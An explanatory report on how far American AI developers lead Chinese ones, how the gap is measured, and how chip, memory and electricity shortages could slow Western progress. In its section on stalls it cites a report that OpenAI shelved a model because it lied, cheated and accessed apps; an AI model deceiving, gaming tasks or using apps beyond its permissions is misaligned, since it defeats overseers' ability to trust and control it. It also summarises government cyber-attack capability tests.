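# Why Western AI progress could stall, and who would then build advanced AI first

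## What does it mean for Western AI to stall, and for a lead to pass?

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Chinese companies come next, and their best models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. That lead makes an American company the most likely to be first to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. But the lead is short enough that a serious interruption in the West could put the outcome in doubt. "The West" here means the United States and its allies, including the European, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms that supply its chips, though nearly all of its leading models are American.

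### Frontier models and what goes into them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the set changes every few months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* also equates the frontier with the state of the art. But the Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, has a looser test for membership: a company's model must outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer seven months behind the leader would pass, so a company can call its model "frontier" without being first or even close to it.

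Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the training software rewards successful attempts.

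Running the finished model is called inference. Every question from a user takes some computing power, and since 2024 developers have found that using more of it on each question gives better answers. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they reply, which helps them most on mathematics, programming and science.

AI progress has three direct drivers: compute (the computing power for training and running models), algorithms and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year and datasets grow 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Compute requires chips, electricity and money, while algorithms and good data come from researchers and their ideas. These inputs also depend on one another. For example, a chip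 shortage slows research as well as training, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute for running its models. Its revenue of $4.5 billion covered less than half of its expenses. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A leading developer could therefore keep growing for a while by outbidding other users, even if the world's supply stopped growing.

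### Who builds them

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that customers use them over the internet and the company keeps the weights.

China has dozens of AI developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own model families. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has its own model, LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Gul considers the number of developers a strength, since one or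 two failures would not remove China from the frontier. Likewise, if one of the three leading US companies stalls, the other two still hold the lead, so a Western stall would have to affect all three.

Europe's main developer is Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023. By the company's own figures, its Large 4 model, released in October 2026, scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI systems on programming work. That is level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and below the 60.9% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, in a cluster that draws 10 megawatts. The *International AI Safety Report* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, at least 400 times as much. With so little computing power, Europe could not quickly take the lead if the American companies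 faltered, however good its researchers are.

### Three things called a stall

People use "stall" or "slowdown" for events with quite different effects on who comes first.

A shared slowdown has a cause that affects every developer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described one in a scenario called "Progress stalls", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces. In it, larger training runs and more powerful reasoning systems bring diminishing returns, and the AI of 2030 is much like that of 2025. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. AI has already improved too much since 2025 for that scenario to come true, but diminishing returns could still set in at a higher level of capability.

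In a shared slowdown, the leader reaches the obstacle first. The gap then narrows, perhaps to nothing, because the follower is still making progress that others have already made, until it meets the same obstacle. Such a slowdown can erase a lead without reversing it, and whoever overcame the obstacle first would be the first to build advanced AI.

A Western-only slowdown leaves rivals free to continue. It is the most direct route to a change of lead, because the follower can use the time the leader loses to catch up. Safety regulation is the usual example. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) raised the possibility that tougher rules would slow American companies just as China accelerated. But the type of cause does not determine whether a slowdown is limited to the West. A sharp drop in investment, one of the possible causes the OECD lists, could slow only American companies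 if investors abandoned them while the Chinese government kept funding Chinese ones.

A release delay postpones a model's publication while its developer keeps training and using models internally. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had planned the launch for October, a month after GPT-6 Astra's. Shelving a model changes what the public can see and buy, but the company keeps its chips, its staff and what they learned from building it.

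Delays of this kind can make a follower look closer than it is. The blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the official launch on 7 April. A rival that matched the best public model in March would still have been behind. A long enough delay does harm, though, because unreleased models earn no revenue. Government orders can also interrupt access after a release. Nolan reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks because of a directive under American export controls, the government's limits on selling advanced technology abroad. Customers lost the use of the models, but Anthropic lost nothing it had built. If such an order also barred a company from training models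 or using them in its own research, the delay would become a Western-only slowdown.

### Measuring a lead

One developer's lead over another can be measured in capability, as the difference between what their models can do on the same day, or in time, as the number of months that separates them. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure differences in capability. The ECI is a single scale fitted to results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty, then finds the capability score that best predicts a model's results across all of them.

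According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, and by 8 ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier moves. By Epoch AI's figures, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Eight points represent 16 months of progress at the slower rate and about seven at the faster one. The measured lag was only four months, which suggests that closed models improved even faster in 2026.

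A lead in time can also be measured backwards or forwards. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability the leader has now. Suppose a follower gains one point a month on some scale of capability. The leader used to gain one point a month too, but has gained two a month for the past six months.

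| | Six months ago | Today | In twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 112 | 136 |
| Follower | 94 | 100 | 112 |

The leader was at 100 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower needs twelve more months to reach 112, so the forward-looking gap is twelve months. If the leader had never sped up, it would be at 106 today and both gaps would be six months. Both gaps measure the same difference in capability, but the backward-looking gap is the time the leader took to cover it, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take.

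Faster progress does not always favour the leader. The effect depends on whether the follower also speeds up. If the leader had climbed from 100 to 106 at one point a month, and both developers then began to gain two points a month, the follower would cover the six points in three months, half the backward-looking gap. When the follower in the table reaches 112, its backward-looking gap will be twelve months, because the leader was there a year before. A forward-looking gap longer than the backward-looking one is therefore a forecast that the lead in time will grow.

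Most published figures are backward-looking because they can be calculated from existing models. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires assumptions about the follower's future chips, researchers and rate of improvement. scaling01 estimated both gaps for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Kimi K3's estimated ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models released four to five months earlier. scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027, depending on whether one extends Moonshot's own trend or the trend for Chinese models as a whole. That is about nine to eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch. The projection is rough because Anthropic had published only a score on its own version of the index, which scaling01 had to convert. Two people could therefore quote "the gap" for the same model and differ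 by a factor of two without either being wrong.

### Catching up and overtaking

A follower catches up when it reaches a level that someone else has already reached, and overtakes when it reaches one that nobody has. Catching up is easier, partly because the leader has shown what is possible and which directions are worth trying.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) suggests how much a follower might save. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, the generation of training data and other research. A company that learns from the leader which ideas worked could skip some of that research and put a larger share of its compute spending into final runs. The Chinese company MiniMax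 did spend a larger share on them, about 23%, but Z.ai's share was 12%, close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so the saving is plausible but unproven.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a developer with less compute could compete. It could invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leader does, copy the leader's innovations, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's stronger one. Only faster invention offers a chance of overtaking the leader. Copying and distillation mainly help a developer keep up, although one that has kept up needs a smaller breakthrough to move ahead. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise says that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

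Chinese companies may also overtake American ones one field at a time. Gul doubts that any single Chinese company will ever beat the American leaders on every measure, but expects different companies to pass them in different areas, as ByteDance arguably has in video generation. These partial leads matter less for advanced AI, because the term refers to ability across most intellectual work. A country could have the best video generator and still be well behind in the programming and research skills that help build the next model.

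For the lead to change, two conditions must therefore hold. First, the leader must slow for long enough, and the forward-looking gap is the better guide to how long that is. In the example above, a leader that stopped completely today would stay ahead for twelve months, although the backward-looking gap is only six. Second, the follower must be able to advance without the leader. During those twelve months, it could copy the leader's ideas and, if the leader's models were still on sale, train on their outputs. To go beyond the leader's level of 112, it would have to make new advances itself.

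## How far ahead are American developers now?

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones on the backward-looking measure. Other published figures range from one month to almost a year, and some analysts measure the gap in percentage points and find it nearly closed. American developers then widened the gap in capability in November 2026 by releasing two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but new Chinese models still match American ones that are only three or four months old.

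### From test scores to months

To estimate a gap in months, researchers give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into a single capability score, and convert differences in score into time.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, borrows its method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026) applied it to DeepSeek V4 Pro, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the one-parameter version that CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

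p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% or 0% as one outstrips the other. A statistical program estimates every θ and δ together, looking for the values that best reproduce the observed results.

On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

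CAISI then converts points into months. It plots each country's frontier models by release date, counting a model as frontier if it beat every earlier model from that country, and fits a straight line through each set. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the lines start with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap in months is the horizontal distance between the lines, or between a Chinese model and the American line.

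A simpler method is to take the American models just below and just above the Chinese one and count the months since each came out. This gives a range instead of a single figure. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they show whether the gap is growing, but they hide sudden breaks in the trend.

Epoch AI's ECI uses the same theory but adds a slope for each benchmark, which measures how sharply its scores rise with capability. A benchmark that barely separates strong models from weak ones therefore has less influence on the result. CAISI instead gives equal weight to each field it tests.

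Both methods give a model a single overall score, but a model can be strong in one field and weaker in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. The gap between two countries also depends on which field is measured.

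### The estimates

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four months to 14. Some of that variation comes from the timing of releases. If the gap is measured as the time since American models first reached the best Chinese model's level, it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. For example, if every Chinese release matches the American level of four months earlier, and releases come three months apart, the gap grows from four months to seven before each new release. An estimate made on launch day therefore shows the gap at its smallest.

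CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was eight months behind the leading American models. On nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

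CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The margin of error on the model's score was 28 points. American models had gained about 460 points in the eight months since GPT-5, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks had a much larger effect, moving the estimate by six months.

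GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, came closer. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

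For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a preliminary ECI score of about 155.5. The fitted lines for the two countries gave a slightly longer lag of 6.1 months. The forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview was 11 months using the line for all Chinese models. Using the steeper lines for individual companies, it was 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 months for Z.ai.

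The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on hacking and found a wider gap between it and American models than in the general scores. In one test from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

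A second test simulated an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so these results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies, but they still allow a comparison between models.

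The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also estimates the cybersecurity gap in months, but it compares closed models with open-weight ones. This is nearly the same as comparing American with Chinese models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro like one released five months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. UK AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 agrees with CAISI's, which is reassuring because the two institutes used different sets of tasks.

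### Why some figures put the gap near zero

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A model that performs 6% worse than another can also be six months behind it.

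Under a logistic function, the same gap in capability produces a larger or smaller gap in scores depending on how hard the task is. The odds of success for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of 14. On a task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 61% of the time, a difference of 51 percentage points. On a task that the weaker model solves 99% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 99.9% of the time, a difference of less than one point. The gap in average scores on easy tests therefore shrinks as both models approach full marks, even if one remains far more capable.

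The individual results that CAISI published for the two models show the effect:

| Benchmark | Content | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics competition | Public | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics competition | Public | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | Public | 74% | 81% |
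| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |

Someone who ran only the first four tests would conclude that DeepSeek had almost caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark suits models from a particular period, so any single set misleads when used to compare models over several years. A test that is too hard for old models and too easy for new ones cannot measure the distance between them.

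Private tests remove another source of error. A model's score on a public benchmark can rise without an equal gain in general ability if its developer trains it on similar tasks or the questions leak into the training data. The table is consistent with this, since DeepSeek's model does much worse on PortBench than on the public software test. But the public hacking benchmark shows the widest gap of all, perhaps because DeepSeek did not train for it. American developers also train towards public tests, so the practice distorts the comparison only to the extent that Chinese developers do it more.

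Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

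Even an independent index depends on how its compiler weights the tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted Intelligence Index, and in July agents and short programming tasks made up 58% of it. Using that index, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, and the fitted lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, the lines never crossed. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right. The ECI is the better guide to who will build advanced AI first because it gives more weight to tests that distinguish between the strongest models.

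Price is another reason for disagreement. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 came within three points of Anthropic's Fable 5 at about a fifth of the cost. A customer with a fixed budget could reasonably call that a Chinese lead. However, there are cheaper American models too. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

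### Unreleased models and the power to run them

All these estimates use release dates, and developers have their models before they release them. The gap between the dates when two developers actually reached a given capability is

actual gap = measured gap + American delay − Chinese delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, six weeks before its launch, would raise scaling01's forward-looking estimate for Moonshot from 8.6 months to about ten.

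Chinese developers' delays are harder to establish, but scaling01 believes that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the gap. In the same July analysis, scaling01 suggested that Kimi K3 seemed close partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both models were later released with higher ECI scores than any model available in July. This supports the explanation, although the scores do not show when the companies finished training the models.

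Tests also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. CAISI limits every model to the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each programming or hacking task. This makes the comparison between models fair, but a developer with more chips can run more copies or let each one work for longer.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. If the two countries had equally good models that needed the same computing power, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. This advantage matters more as AI models do more of the research that produces their successors. Chinese developers can offset some of the difference with models that need less computing power, but not every Chinese model is efficient. Artificial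 Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's October model wrote 150 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models.

Safety features can make American models look weaker at hacking and biology than they are. American developers block many requests in these fields, and testers count a blocked task as a failure. CAISI and UK AISI had some of these safeguards switched off for their capability tests, but most private testers use the public versions.

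### Has the gap widened since July?

The gap seemed to be closing in October. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. It scored 55, and the leader, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 58. The headline of Le Fil IA's *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at one month.

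Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026), so the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top model grew from three points to ten in less than three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave a similar gap of 11 to 12 points, although it listed a lower score for Moonshot's model, 46 to 47. The October gap was about as small as the one between Kimi K3 and Fable 5 in the summer, so on this index the gap widened with the November releases.

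The ECI shows a jump as well. Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 174 for Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. The best public American model in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162. American models gained about 12 points in four months, after averaging about 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the gain may be an artefact of revised scores, because Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 between two of its publications. Subtracting three points still leaves a rate about twice the average. Bogaart and colleagues warn that one model is a single data point. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra, from a second American company, alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

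In July, Kimi K3 was about 6.5 ECI points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. To be no further behind now, Moonshot's best model would need an ECI of about 167, which is 12 points higher than Kimi K3's. At the rate scaling01 calculated for Moonshot, 13.8 points a year, the company would have gained only about four points by October. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have beaten that trend, but it would have had to gain three times as much as the trend predicts to keep the gap from growing.

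The new benchmark GDPx also shows a clear American lead. It consists of 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so every Chinese model scored lower than that. The two leaders achieved their scores even though their safeguards blocked some of the tasks. Even these models fail most of the tasks, so GDPx avoids the crowding near full marks that hides differences on older tests. But it appeared only in November, so it cannot show how the gap has changed since July.

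The backward-looking gap has changed less. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks, where Moonshot's October model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June. That is a four-month lag at release, and the institute concludes that the cybersecurity gap has "broadly held" since its July estimate of four to seven months. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, so the model may be more capable than these tests suggest. EconoTimes cites another index on which it matched an American model 93 days after the American model's release. By early December, the American models it had matched were about four and a half to six months old.

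The forward-looking gap appears to have grown because the American models' scores rose more in the same number of months. On scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot and Z.ai gain 13.8 and 16.2 points a year. If those rates continue past Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161, the lines reach Fable 5.2's score of 174 between October and December 2027, 11 to 13 months after its release. The same lines give a gap of just under nine months for Mythos Preview. An error of three points in Fable 5.2's score would change its gap by two to three months. Faster Chinese progress would shorten the gap, but progress could also be slower, since EconoTimes reports that the next models from both companies may be late.

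On present evidence, then, Chinese developers would need roughly a year to reach the level that Anthropic made public in November.

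## Could shortages of chips or electricity slow Western AI?

Shortages of memory chips and slow connections to the electricity grid already limit how fast American developers can add computing power. Each probably delays them by at most a few months per year, so neither would quickly erase a lead of roughly a year. Losing Taiwan's chip factories could set American developers back by one to three years.

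### From design to data centre

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most Western AI chips, but none of them manufactures its own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for them, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML's output therefore limits how many advanced factories can open, although other parts of the supply chain have run short first.

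One reason is that AI still uses only a small share of advanced wafers. The four designers took about 12% of them in 2025, and makers of phones, PCs and networking chips took most of the rest. AI companies could get more by outbidding those customers, without waiting for a new factory. That room to expand is shrinking, because Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, use a newer TSMC process and AI demand keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that advanced wafers will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

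The next step is advanced packaging. TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose dense wiring carries data between them much faster than an ordinary circuit board could. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity. The shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put its capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost five times as many.

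Memory then became the main bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Demand for HBM rises faster than the number of AI chips because each new generation carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. All three suppliers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines.

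TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before shipping. The chip then needs a data centre with enough power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A new power line or a large gas turbine can take longer than that, so a building may be finished before its electricity supply is ready.

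### Slower growth in chips, faster progress in models

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

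There has been no such pause in shipments of Google's chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the second. Epoch AI estimated that the whole world had the equivalent of only about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025.

The total computing power of chips in use can keep growing even if chip sales stop growing. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of all the computing power sold to date. If sales then stayed at that level, the total would still grow by 60% in the next year, 38% in the year after and 27% in the third. It would stop growing only if sales fell so far that new chips just replaced old ones.

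Newer chips can also do more useful work than their raw computing power suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, and newer chips are faster at this as well as at arithmetic.

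The slowdown after 2023 did not slow progress in AI models. Epoch AI found that from April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast as over the previous two years. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning probably explain much of this. Some of it may also be a delayed effect of the 2023 boom, because developers need time to install chips and train models on them. If so, the slower growth since 2024 may not have had its full effect yet.

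The leading developers have also increased their share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the computing power of the chips on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put growth in the largest training runs at fivefold a year. Developers can keep expanding training runs twice as fast as the supply of chips for a while, by taking chips from other users or moving them from experiments to final training runs, but eventually growth in training must fall towards growth in supply.

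### Electricity

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA expects them to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Much of the new demand comes from a few very large sites. Morales (2026) reports in the headline of *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that 93 large "AI factories" have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (GW). Individual sites are also growing, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW if past trends continued. Running all year, it would use about 79 TWh, or 8% of the IEA's projected total for all data centres.

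The IEA's projection already allows for shortages. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, with a timeline of up to six years. Because of these bottlenecks, the agency's central projection is still close to its 2025 one, even though technology companies have sharply increased their spending.

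The IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, an average of about 25% a year. Computing power can grow faster than electricity use because chips are becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for electrical power doubles every ten, so computing power per watt at the largest sites rises about 1.4-fold a year.

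Multiplying the two growth rates gives an estimate of growth in computing power. The estimate for 2025 is about 2.1-fold, a little below the measured growth in chip sales. For the years to 2030, it is about 1.8-fold a year. If the IEA is right about electricity, computing power would keep growing, but noticeably more slowly. The estimate is rough because the electricity figures cover the whole world, while the efficiency figure comes from a few record-breaking sites.

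Grid connections are the hardest part to speed up with money alone. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA estimates that up to 1,600 GW could connect in the near term if grid operators used better technology and offered more flexible terms. For example, a data centre that agreed to use less power during the few hours when the grid is most strained might not have to wait for a new transmission line.

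Some American developers are bypassing the grid by burning gas on site. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects in the United States, but only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building, according to the IEA. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its data centre uses, because it must keep spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA expects data centres to have about 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that figure includes the spare generators, it would meet roughly 9 to 21 GW of demand. That would help considerably, but it would not be enough for all the large AI sites now planned.

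### Local opposition and moratoriums

Many Americans do not want data centres near their homes. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres that CNBC counted in 10 states. Developers cannot easily avoid such votes by building in remote areas. Of the 21 large American AI sites that Kauf counted as under construction in June 2026, 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

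A local ban usually moves a project elsewhere. The developer loses the time it spent on permits and must join another grid queue, but the chips can go to a different site in the meantime. A statewide ban would have much the same effect on a larger scale, and would do more harm in a state with many projects, such as Virginia or Texas.

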